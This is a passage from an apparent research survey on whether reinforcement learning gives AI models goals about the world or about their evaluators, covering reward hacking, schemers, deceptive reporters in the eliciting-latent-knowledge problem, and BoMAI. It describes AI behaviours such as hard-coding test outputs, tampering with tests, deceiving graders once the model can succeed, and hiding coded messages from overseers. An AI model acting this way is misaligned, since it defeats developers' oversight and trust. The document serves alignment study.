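Developers can reduce the number of mistakes by training only on cases where the evaluators are sure of the answer. If one verdict in 100,000 were then a predictable mistake, it would take 136 million verdicts to produce 1,360 such mistakes. With no such mistakes, training would favor neither goal, and the one with the head start would prevail.

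One difficulty is that evaluators can be confident but wrong, especially about common misconceptions. A commenter on Cotra's essay raised another difficulty, that the model would get no training on subjects where people are uncertain, which may be where developers most want its help.

The same commenter described a way to use uncertain cases, at least for an ideal evaluator whose confidence always matches how often they are right. If this evaluator is 90 percent confident in each of 1,000 independent answers, about 100 of them should be wrong. An AI that agrees with the evaluator on all 1,000 is almost certainly repeating the evaluator's beliefs, because the chance that all of those beliefs are true is less than 1 in 10^45. Developers could penalise such patterns without knowing which answers are wrong. The commenter acknowledged that real people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy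 this well. Cotra replied that careful choice of questions, AI assistance and consistency checks should all narrow the gap in reward between honest and dishonest behaviour, but would probably not close it.

Developers can also stop training before the evidence against the world goal has built up. Burns and colleagues found that large models often learned the right answers first and their supervisors' mistakes later. In reinforcement learning, an agent may never encounter the mistakes. *The behavioral selection model*, a December 2025 essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, says that many current models probably finish training without using some tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. But developers train for longer to make models more capable, so stopping early to protect the world goal may also limit what the model can do.

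### Three reasons to expect honesty anyway

Some researchers expect gradient descent to favour honest behaviour even when dishonesty gets more reward. Cotra considers three arguments for this view in *Appendices* and finds none persuasive.

One argument is that honesty is easier, because a liar has to keep track of what is true while presenting something else, which people find tiring. Cotra accepts that this might tip the balance toward honesty if it earned almost as much reward as dishonesty. But she expects it to earn much less, because human graders have large blind spots. Most people are rarely in situations where lying would benefit them greatly. Those who are, such as undercover agents whose lives depend on it, often lie despite the difficulty. Cotra also notes that people find lying hard because of their evolutionary history, which an AI doesn't share.

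Another argument is that early lessons last. While Alex is still weak, its graders catch and penalise its tricks, so it might develop a dislike of tricks that persists once it could get away with them. Similarly, most adults don't steal even when nobody is watching, partly because they were caught as children. Cotra replies that early training could instil many other attitudes that happened to go with good scores, such as curiosity or a dislike of sameness. She also doubts that a dislike of tricks, if Alex did develop one, would survive large and consistent rewards for deception. Alex would also differ from a child from the start, because it would already have read about AI training.

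The last argument is that gradient descent has often worked better than theory predicted. Theorists might have expected it to get stuck on poor solutions, or expected models with too many parameters to memorise their data and fail on new examples, but neither happened in the way they feared. Cotra answers that "working well" in these cases meant getting a high score, in training or on new data. The same record therefore suggests that gradient descent will be good at finding whatever earns the most reward, including deception when that earns more.

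Cotra also says she would change her mind if researchers made many successful predictions, in different areas, that a model would learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for because gradient descent more naturally produces that goal. For example, they might take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

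This is a demanding test, because most known examples of inductive bias involve goals that earn equal reward. Cotra mentions an agent trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and when the agent later had to choose between yellow objects and gems, it chose yellow objects. Both goals had earned full reward in training, so the example doesn't show that a bias can prevail when another goal would score higher. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments come closer, because they often gave correct answers even when copying would have fit the labels better. But they hardly did so once copying became easy.

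### Getting past the clumsy stage

Another commenter on Cotra's essay argued that gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so a model can't jump from honesty to skilled manipulation. If skill at manipulation also grows smoothly, the model must first become a clumsy manipulator that can fool poor graders but not good ones. Developers can penalise clumsy manipulation by setting traps and bringing in good graders at random. Gradient descent would then move away from manipulation before the model became skilled at it, even if skilled manipulation would have earned the highest reward. The path to helpful behaviour has no such low-reward stage, although the commenter admitted that it might still be hard to find.

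The argument depends on Alex needing to practise manipulation to get good at it, but not on Alex developing a conscience. A reply described how Alex could skip the practice. Alex learns psychology and clear communication from harmless work, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science. From time to time it considers deceiving a grader, judges correctly that it would get caught, and behaves honestly. Once its skills are good enough, it judges that it won't get caught, and its first attempt succeeds.

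In this scenario, Alex already wants reward during the honest period. The traps work against models that manipulate whenever they can, but a model that waits until it can succeed never gives the developers anything to penalise. Another reply was that smooth growth can still be very steep, particularly in models that learn between training steps by using a memory. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent starts to care about reward before or after it becomes attached to something else.

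### Which thoughts does reward reinforce?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that attachment to something other than reward usually comes first. In Turner's example, you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward. The reward makes you more likely to go out for pizza again, but it makes you care about reward for its own sake only if you were already choosing pizza to get reward.

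The same should apply to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in the bin. At that moment, the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so training strengthens computations about those. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it will already be a robot that puts trash away, and it will have no reason to want the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

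Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it did not produce humans who care mainly about that. Turner adds that training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

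This last reply holds only when pursuing reward and pursuing the outcome earn the same reward. When graders reward a failure that looks like a success, pursuing reward has the advantage. Turner's point about active thoughts doesn't depend on equal rewards, because it concerns which thoughts are there to reinforce when a reward arrives. It works best for agents that know nothing about reward when training begins. According to the essay, Turner had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models.

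Turner's argument also depends on the learning method. It covers policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions according to the rewards that follow. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question on the LessWrong forum, cites the writer gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

### A robot that wants diamonds

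*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) tries to turn this account into a training plan. The purpose is to test whether training can give an AI a goal about a chosen thing in the world, in this case diamonds. The plan therefore counts as a success if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even though in Turner's story it goes on to kill everyone.

The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data, including recordings of people walking towards diamonds because they want them. This should give it a concept of a diamond. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place, so that it doesn't learn to seek shiny objects in general. At this stage the AI knows nothing about its training and cannot plan far ahead, so it can't pretend. Learning a rule like "if there is a diamond, go to it" takes only a small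 change to a network that already has the concept.

The tasks then get harder. The AI starts by walking to a diamond and later has to win simulated chess games and solve difficult real-world mazes, but each task ends near a diamond. Because the AI keeps getting reward by using its concept of a diamond, training keeps strengthening that concept and puts little pressure on the AI to replace it. By the time the AI understands its own training, it wants diamonds, and it protects that goal because losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

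Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objected that an AI trained this way would be a simple robot that steers towards diamonds, since training focused on diamonds would never teach it to think. Soares also expected any goal about diamonds to break up into goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to a diamond. Turner replied that the AI could have such goals in addition to the intended one. Turner agreed that getting the right goal to form is hard and a main risk to the plan, but considered this a research problem that fairly simple measures might solve.

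The plan also relies on almost perfect evaluation. The trainers can see whether a diamond is there, and Turner allows for mistaken rewards only if they don't happen too often. In the worked example, this means k stays near zero while the goal forms. The AI would need to become attached to diamonds before its tasks became too hard for people to judge, and then protect that attachment from the mistaken rewards that followed.

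### A model that already knows what reward is

Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. For this reason, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) withdraws one of the original arguments, which was that a desire for reward would have to form early to become the main goal, and that early on the AI wouldn't know about reward. A model that has read about reward may already have thoughts about it, and training can strengthen them like any others. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models may also have learned from their reading that clever AIs pursue reward.

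Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser on its own. To disprove this, a trained system that could have either reward or the completed task, but not both, would have to choose reward more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself.

An AI could fall well short of this standard and still have an evaluator goal. Turner separates reward optimisation, such as overwriting the reward function to always give the maximum, from specification gaming, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program instead of making it work. A coding agent that cares about passing the tests, whether or not the program works, has an evaluator goal even if it never thinks about the reward number. So the measurement regress could remain a problem even if Turner is right about reward optimisers.

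A commenter on the 2025 essay made a similar point about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from that year. The commenter thought o3 has, in some weak sense, the goal to "solve the task", but that this goal is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the testing code. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could.

### Motives that cause their own selection

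Mallen and Shlegeris combine these considerations in a framework that treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training strengthens it because of the actions it leads to. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some result X. To predict which motivations will last, they draw a causal graph that includes X and ask whether an AI that pursues X would also cause its own selection.

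In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Reward determines how much influence a pattern will have when the AI is in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of 100 tests wrongly fail correct code. An agent that wants correct code then passes 97 tests, while one that wants reward passes all 100. A *schemer* also passes all 100. It wants something that comes after selection, such as power in the distant future, and earns reward so that it will still be around to get it.

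A mixture of motives can also pass all 100. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the intended motivation might keep most of the influence while a few smaller unintended ones "fill in the suboptimal cracks in behavior". Here, the agent would want correct code but also have a habit of writing in the expected output when a test seemed wrong. This world goal with an exception could be fairly harmless if the habit stayed limited to faulty tests.

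Training could also change what the agent believes without changing its goal. After losing reward on the three faulty tests, an agent that wants to do what its developers want might conclude that they want the expected outputs hard-coded. It would behave like the agent with the bad habit, but it should stop once the developers convince it that they don't want this. Since such an agent acts on what it believes developers want, they can change the instructions during training to match what the scoring rewards. If they tell the agent to pass every test by any means, an agent that follows instructions loses no reward on the faulty ones.

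The framework combines selection with an implicit prior over motivations, which includes everything that makes one motivation more likely than another apart from the behaviour it produces. The prior might favour the intended motivation, because developers describe it at length and the model may already have the relevant concepts. But Mallen and Shlegeris also think that general motivations such as reward-seeking may need fewer parameters, because a single motivation covers every situation. They compare the outcome to a draw from a Bayesian posterior, in which a motivation that scores slightly below the maximum can still be drawn if its prior is high enough.

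Some parts of the prior fade as training continues. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this to happen to the habits a model picks up from human text, which are the source of much of the hope for the intended motivation. Other parts can keep their effect. For example, a schemer that spends all of training earning reward might lose its distant goal through disuse and end up wanting reward for its own sake.

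The framework leaves out a lot, as its authors acknowledge. If each change to a network depends heavily on what the network already does, a graph of a single episode won't predict the result. For example, an AI caught cheating a few times early on might never try a subtler trick that would have worked. The graph also omits an AI's reflection on its own motives, which one commenter expected to be among the main influences on powerful systems.

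### How long a good start lasts

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) puts some numbers on the contest between priors and rewards. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, models an agent that chooses among three actions. Each action a has a reward r(a) and a probability π(a), and the probability depends on a number called a logit. In one step of policy-gradient training,

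change in logit of a ∝ π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

An action's probability rises faster the more it earns above the average and the more often the agent already takes it. So when two actions tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely gains more, and Geodesic proves that the ratio between their probabilities keeps rising. The same holds for two motives that produce equally good behaviour in training. In three simulated runs that began with different shares of an aligned and a misaligned motive, success rates in training were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

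The result changes when the rewards differ. In Geodesic, an honest attempt at the task gets an average reward of 0.8, because the agent can solve only 80 percent of the problems, while a hack that always works gets a reward of 1. If the two start out equally likely, the agent learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the agent first learns to make honest attempts, which looks like success, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. In simulations with small batches of attempts, an agent with a safe starting point sometimes found the hack early by chance and learned it.

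According to the formula, how fast a rare hack grows depends on how often the agent tries it, so a hack that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to take over. This protects the world goal far better than the earlier calculation with verdicts suggested. Ten more bits of head start would have offset fewer than two mistakes in that calculation, but making the hack 2^10 times rarer means it needs about a thousand times as much training to take over. At odds of 2^9,000 to 1, the agent would never try the hack, and the evaluator's mistakes would never count against honest behaviour.

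An agent that is unlikely to want to please the evaluator may still act as if it does. For example, an agent that wants working code may hard-code a test's expected output because it is confused, or because it has seen programmers do so. If the action earns reward, training strengthens whatever led to it. A goal about the world is therefore most likely to survive training when mistakes that earn reward are hard to stumble on, and a language model that has read about many kinds of cheating could stumble on a lot of them.

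### How many kinds of task does it take?

Geodesic's agent has only one task. *Physics of RL* (2026) examines what happens with many, using a toy model of when training leads an agent to think about its reward. Researchers had already seen this kind of reasoning emerge in a real training run. In the toy model, every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. In environment i, the expected reward is

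R_i = p_i S_i + (1 − p_i) L_i

Here p_i is the probability that the agent reasons about reward. S_i, the *reward-seeking skill*, is its average reward when it does, and L_i, the *local skill*, is its average reward when it relies on habits suited to that environment. If p_i depends on a logit z_i, following the gradient of this expression gives

dz_i/dt ∝ p_i (1 − p_i)(S_i − L_i)

Reward-seeking grows as long as it earns more reward than the local habits do, but it grows slowly while it is rare. Both skills also improve in proportion to how often the agent uses them. At first the agent nearly always uses its local habits, so they get most of the practice. In a single environment, they often come to earn as much as reward-seeking before it has become common, and it then stops growing. Reward-seeking can still become dominant if the local habits improve slowly, or if it improves quickly enough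 to make up for its lack of practice.

More environments help reward-seeking if it transfers between them. Thinking about what the grader will reward in a maze may make an agent more likely to do the same when it writes a sonnet, while skill at mazes helps little with sonnets. Suppose reward-seeking begins in one attempt per thousand, earns 0.2 more than the local habits, and transfers completely, while the local habits don't transfer at all and need 50 units of training to close the gap. By a rough calculation from the equation, reward-seeking takes off after about 5,000/N units with N environments, so it takes off before the local habits close the gap if there are more than 100 environments. If it begins in one attempt per ten thousand, it needs more than 1,000 environments.

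*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. In its simulations, which use up to 10,000 environments, the threshold also rises as the starting probability falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held when the environments differed, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. Turner had similarly suggested in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in every task but each specialised habit in only a few.

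The model rests on several assumptions that its author calls strong and unrealistic. It assumes that either way of thinking can eventually earn full reward, that practice at one never improves the other, and that effects from different environments simply add up. It also assumes that training covers all the environments at once, although real developers often move from easy tasks to hard ones. The post proposes experiments to measure the skills and the transfer in small language models, but reports only simulations.

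One commenter wanted the model to account for how hard skills are to learn. If reward-seeking is an easier way to learn to perform well because it works everywhere, it should win out however rare it is at first. But if it relies on the local skills to get anything done, there may be no point in learning it. Another commenter asked what the model distinguishes. The author replied that it only separates agents that think about their grading from agents that don't, and that those that do might still behave perfectly well outside training. The commenter objected that this confuses planning ahead with treating the reward process as something to influence, since an agent can do either without the other.

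The most important objection in the world goal's favour came from a commenter who pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Asking "what does the user need?" is also useful in a maze, a sonnet or a program, so varied training should favour this habit over narrow ones, just as it favours asking what the grader wants. If both habits transfer equally well, S − L in the equation becomes the difference in reward between them, which comes from the graders' mistakes. If graders wrongly reward bad work in 2 percent of cases, that difference might be about 0.02, and asking what the grader wants would gain on the other habit a tenth as fast as in the example with a gap of 0.2.

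## Can training be given a bias toward the world?

Developers don't have to accept whatever bias a network has. They can add a penalty to the training objective, so that training minimises

error on the labels + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the penalty is larger for a human simulator than for a direct translator. If the labels contain no mistakes, both have the same error, and even a small difference in penalty makes the translator the better solution. If graders make predictable mistakes, the human simulator has the lower error, and the penalty has to outweigh that advantage as well.

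Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels and looked for something to penalise. The two reporters give the same answers in training, so the penalty had to depend on how a reporter works. A penalty on complexity fails once the predictor is large enough, and they then tried several other penalties.

### Penalising computation

A penalty on the number of computational steps should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, which has to do its own inference from the footage instead of reusing the predictor's.

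But looking things up in a very large predictor can also take many steps. Suppose a person's reasoning about a scene takes a billion steps, and translating an answer means checking one in a thousand of the predictor's variables. With ten billion variables, the translator takes ten million steps and is a hundred times faster than the simulator. With ten trillion variables, it takes ten billion steps and is ten times slower.

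This comparison assumes that simulating a person takes a fixed number of steps. In hard cases, nobody can compute exactly what follows from the footage, so a simulator gives better answers the longer it runs. If a lock has fifty linked gears, the predictor has already tracked every gear to predict the later footage, and a translator only has to read off whether the bolt is closed. A simulator has to trace the gears again from the pictures or make more mistakes.

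Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the penalty works only if the training set contains such locks and the translator can solve them. Translation must also be the best way to save time. A simulator that had memorised how this type of lock behaves would save time too, and training might produce one first. Christiano and colleagues still thought this penalty was more promising than the one on complexity, because they could not rule out that a suitably hard training set exists.

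The penalty looks weaker for a language model. The vault's predictor doesn't need to compute what the people watching will believe, so a human simulator has to do all of that computation itself. A language model predicts what people will say, so it may already compute their beliefs. A human simulator could then look up its answer too, and would no longer be slower.

### Reading the predictor early

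The reporters also differ in where they get their information. The predictor produces the footage at the end of its computation. A human simulator needs that footage, while a direct translator needs only the earlier variables that represent the diamond.

Developers could use this difference by letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalising it for the computation the predictor needs to produce them. In a neural network, this would be like attaching a question-answerer to every layer and preferring those attached to early layers. The penalty also has to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and redo the predictor's work itself.

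Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, but the screen later rips, revealing the theft to people watching the footage. Say the predictor predicts the theft after 40 units of computation and the rip after 90. A direct translator can report the theft at 40, but a human simulator has to wait until 90 because its answer depends on whether the watchers will notice.

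Christiano and colleagues found a case where the order reverses. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After 20 units of computation, it is already certain that the watchers will believe the diamond is safe, but it takes 40 to determine whether the robber steals it.

A reporter can exploit this by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. Training would favour this rule if it ever saved time on a training case. For example, a harmless fault might freeze the camera's picture while the diamond stays where it is. The watchers' belief is then settled early and happens to be correct, so the rule gives the right answer sooner than a direct translator could. But when the competent robber steals the diamond, the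 same rule still answers "safe".

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might determine if the diamond is in the room by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187. If developers rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator's answers would become gibberish. A human simulator reads only the variables for the footage, so it keeps working after any change that doesn't affect them.

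Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for working well with many different predictors. A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who has seen the predictions. The penalty would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of such predictors, so if a translator works with 2^50 predictors and a simulator with 2^5,000, their penalties are 50 bits and 5,000 bits.

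A simulator can avoid nearly all of this penalty by storing a description of one particular predictor. It compares the description with the actual predictor and gives human-like answers if they match and nonsense otherwise. It therefore works with only one predictor, fewer than the translator does.

The description makes the simulator longer, which matters if there is also a penalty on complexity. But an enormous predictor can have a short description, as an atom-level model does. If, to use invented numbers, a human simulator takes 100,000 bits, a direct translator takes 120,000, and the predictor's physical laws take 5,000, then the simulator with its built-in check takes 105,000 bits and is still shorter than the translator. If the predictor took 50,000 bits to describe, the simulator would take 150,000 and the penalty would favor the translator.

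Two entrants in a prize competition the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022 tried to repair this penalty. They proposed also penalising any reporter that a small edit, such as deleting the check, could make work with many predictors. The Center replied that the reporter's program could be so scrambled that finding and removing the check would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. If the simulator starts out much shorter and faster than the translator, it may remain so after scrambling.

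### Comparing answers across cases

All of these penalties are based on how a reporter handles one case at a time. Christiano and colleagues also suggested comparing its answers across cases. Suppose two sequences of actions and their footage are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that describes tampering in that case and denies it in the other looks suspicious. If developers choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter has to prepare for an enormous number of them, and answering truthfully might take less computation.

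The objection is that a reporter could instead learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some consistent false story always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. The difficulty of finding such a story depends mostly on the people doing the checking, so it may stay the same while translation gets harder as the predictor grows. They considered this argument far from conclusive, and thought some check might still give the translator a large speed advantage.

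Farquhar and colleagues studied contrast-consistent probes on language models, which had to pass a much simpler consistency check. Many of the probes still found something other than the truth. A single consistency rule is far weaker than random comparisons across many cases, but it failed as one would expect from the objection, because many things besides the truth are consistent.

An added bias can have a large effect in a real network and still fail when the evaluator becomes easy to predict. This happened with the confidence term that Burns and colleagues tested.

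### What the prize entries tried

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. It gave the larger awards to proposals that survived every counterexample it had already published. It then described a new counterexample for each main family of ideas.

Several entrants started by considering two vaults with identical footage, one with the diamond inside and one with the diamond gone. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, but a direct translator gives different answers. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

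The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person who saw the footage would think there was a 5 percent chance of theft, the reporter reports a theft in a random 5 percent of such cases. Its answers vary with the state, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is there.

Developers could try to rule out random answers by rewarding only useful ones. Another AI could try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, which should be hard if the answers are random. But a reporter could pass information to that AI in a code, by varying its wording without changing the meaning. Developers could respond by allowing only short answers. The reporter could then hide the code in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Even if developers excluded irrelevant questions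 like these, the reporter could still hide the code in its answers about the many details of a suspected theft that the footage doesn't settle.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber keeps trying to put up a screen in front of the camera, taking a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Almost nothing about the theft has changed since the ninth attempt, yet the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Penalising such jumps would work if similar situations always had similar representations in the predictor. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the representation but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly,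 and the penalty would fall on it instead of the human simulator.

Other entrants wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which direct translation is easy, and then strengthen it in small steps while penalising large changes to the reporter. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will need only small updates to stay honest. This approach could fail if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of making predictions. Even if the new method contributes very little to the predictions at first, translating from it would require a complete new set of rules. If those rules are longer than a human simulator, adding a human simulator for the new method only would be a smaller change. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the information in the predictor.

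The proposal closest to the measurement regress was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate some H(M) with M larger than N, which is better than any evaluator the developers used but can still miss some kinds of tampering. Developers could label each example with the number of its evaluator, so that the reporter has to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes and can't just simulate one very good evaluator. The simplest solution may then be to model how the developers produced the labels for each number. If someone asks this model for evaluator one million's answer, there is no reason to expect that answer to be true, because no such evaluator ever existed.

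Most of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Each penalty forces the simulator to add something, such as a check or a code, but under this assumption it remains simpler and faster even with the addition. If the two reporters were closer in complexity and speed, the same penalties might be enough. In the original report, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50 percent.

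### Two answers from one model

Christiano's 2021 proposal for honest question-answering aims to directly remove the human simulator's advantage in simplicity. In the earlier illustration, the simulator adds 1,000 bits to a world model of N bits, and the direct translator adds 10,000 because it includes a second account of language.

The proposal is to build both question-answerers and use the account of language to shorten the description of the rest of the network, offsetting the length it adds. The network has two *heads*, output components that share a world model. One head answers by direct translation and the other predicts what a person would say. Training sets the network's parameters in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and about half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, including the people, on the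 condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions where people are known to be right.

To see how the condition saves bits, imagine filling in the second half at random and starting again whenever the heads disagree. Most randomly chosen models of a person would use words wrongly. If only one in 2^10,000 of them uses words as the translation head does, the condition eliminates all the others, and picking out the right model from those that remain takes 10,000 fewer bits. The total is

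(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The opening bracket contains half the world model and both heads, and the closing bracket contains the other half minus the saving. A human simulator alone also takes N + 1,000 bits, so the 9,000-bit gap is gone.

The saving depends on how often a random model of a person would get language right. If one in 2^6,000 did, the condition would save only 6,000 bits, and the two-headed model would take N + 5,000 bits.

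At best, the scheme makes the two solutions equal. As Christiano wrote, it can't create a preference for the truth. A network can always meet the condition by building a copy of the translation head's rules into its model of a person, which takes about 10,000 bits. The condition therefore can't save more bits than the translation head added.

Training with a plain simplicity prior could in principle find the same trick, by producing a network that stores the condition and works out the missing half of the world model from it. But the network would have to solve an extremely hard search problem every time it answered a question. Christiano's scheme does the search during training. This is still a search within a search, because each change to the first half changes which second halves are acceptable. Christiano hoped to alternate between updating the two halves, as developers do with generative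 adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another learns to detect fakes.

### A more careful labelling process

To break the tie, Christiano added the two labelling processes described earlier. The simple process, a person at the scene, takes 1,000 bits to predict, and the more careful one takes 2,000. The heads have to agree only on questions that the simple process gets right. The head whose answers the developers will use must also match the careful labels on questions that the simple process gets wrong.

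That rules out a head that predicts the simple process as the source of the final answers. The remaining combinations compare as follows.

| Head that gives the final answers | Other head | Bits for both heads | Bits recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Truth | Careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Careful process | Simple process | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000 | at least N + 1,000 |
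| Careful process | Careful process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Careful process | Truth | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |

The combination Christiano wanted, in the top row, has the lowest total, and the third row has the next lowest. The third row's total is higher than the top row's only if the careful and simple processes would agree on the easy questions in more than one in 2^1,000 randomly chosen world models. Christiano thought this plausible because the careful process normally gives the same answer as the person at the scene.

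The preference for the truth comes entirely from the extra 1,000 bits needed to predict the careful process, and the role encoding avoids those bits. If a pointer to the label takes 1,000 bits, using it for both heads gives a total of N + 1,000, which is another tie with the truth. A single predictable mistake in the labels would break that tie in favour of the evaluator.

Christiano's remaining step was therefore to limit such mistakes. Suppose a person counting the chairs in a room misses one hidden behind a table, and the careful process misses it too. The wrong label favours the human simulator only if the model has detected the chair and can predict that people will overlook it. Developers could let the model explain why a label might be wrong, and train only on pairs of answers where they are sure one is better. A model might learn to produce elaborate false explanations, but Christiano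 expected the earlier steps to make this no easier than telling the truth. He called the whole proposal a work in progress and doubted that many of its details would last.

### Using the condition for something else

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked on the scheme with Christiano and described many ways it could fail in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One problem is that the calculation assumes the network puts the people in the second half and nearly everything else in the first, but specifying that division may itself take bits. Hubinger thought that networks able to grow during training might avoid this if the penalty on size increased in proportion to size.

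A more serious problem is that the first half of a network can also save bits by imposing a condition on the second half that has nothing to do with honest answers. A human simulator could require, for example, that the world model never contradict itself. Suppose this saves 50,000 bits. A truthful model could impose the same condition in addition to its own, but the savings may overlap. If a consistent world model is already likely to contain people who use language correctly, requiring the heads to agree eliminates fewer candidates. That requirement might then save 7,000 bits instead of 10,000, and the truthful model would still need 3,000 more bits than the simulator.

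Under the most damaging condition of this kind, the first half would require the world model to predict the end of every training video from its beginning. This would determine most of the world model, including its model of how people talk, so the agreement between the heads would save almost nothing.

To fix this, Hubinger proposed testing the condition on every possible input instead of on the training set. The network could then exploit real data only by specifying which inputs are real, which might take about as many bits as the world model itself. But many possible inputs are so strange that a person would misunderstand them, and the two heads should disagree on those. The condition therefore needs an exemption for questions the person wouldn't understand.

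The exemption creates a new problem, which Hubinger called "rocks for brains". A model of a person who understands nothing meets the condition most easily, because every question is then exempt. Since such a person is so simple, the condition no longer eliminates many candidates, and the 10,000 bits are never recovered. Hubinger considered this nearly fatal for the repaired scheme. A possible fix is to define a set of basic facts on which the heads must always agree, without referring to what anyone understands.

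The network could also save bits by choosing a model of people whose behaviour keeps the world simple. Describing what someone would do after living for a million years is complicated, and no training example includes such a person. A world model in which people always choose to die earlier can leave this description out, so it is shorter, even though its prediction is false. Hubinger found a version of the training rule that weakens this incentive, but had no proof that it would carry over to neural networks.

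### Penalising memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed an idealised agent, BoMAI, that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The proposal has a formal theorem behind it and uses neither heads nor reporters. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI tries to maximise reward only for the current episode, and it can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside the room should be useless to BoMAI.

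The argument fails if BoMAI has the wrong idea of what its reward is. The reward might be the number that the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all of BoMAI's experience. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could benefit from persuading the operator to do something outside the room that later changes the stored number. More experience in the room wouldn't show which hypothesis is right, so Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that favors the first.

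The prior penalises the memory that a world model needs during an episode. Each world model is a simple abstract computer with a short memory tape and an unlimited one. It can use the unlimited tape only between episodes, and it has to output all of an episode's rewards before the episode ends. If those rewards depend only on events in the room, the model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode is over, but if they depend on what the operator will do outside, it has to work that out during the episode, using the short tape.

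A model with a short tape of ℓ cells gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 1/2, each extra cell halves the weight. With β at 1/1,024, each extra cell divides the weight by 1,024, or 2^10, so a model that needs 40 extra cells to represent the outside world starts out 2^400 times less probable. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also counted the computer's internal states, because doubling the number of states gives a model as much extra storage as adding a cell.

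They call a world model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. The theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen world model is always benign) = 1

Developers can make this outcome as likely as they want by making the penalty on memory severe enough. The proof shows that with a small enough β, BoMAI will probably settle on models that use no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The proof then assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

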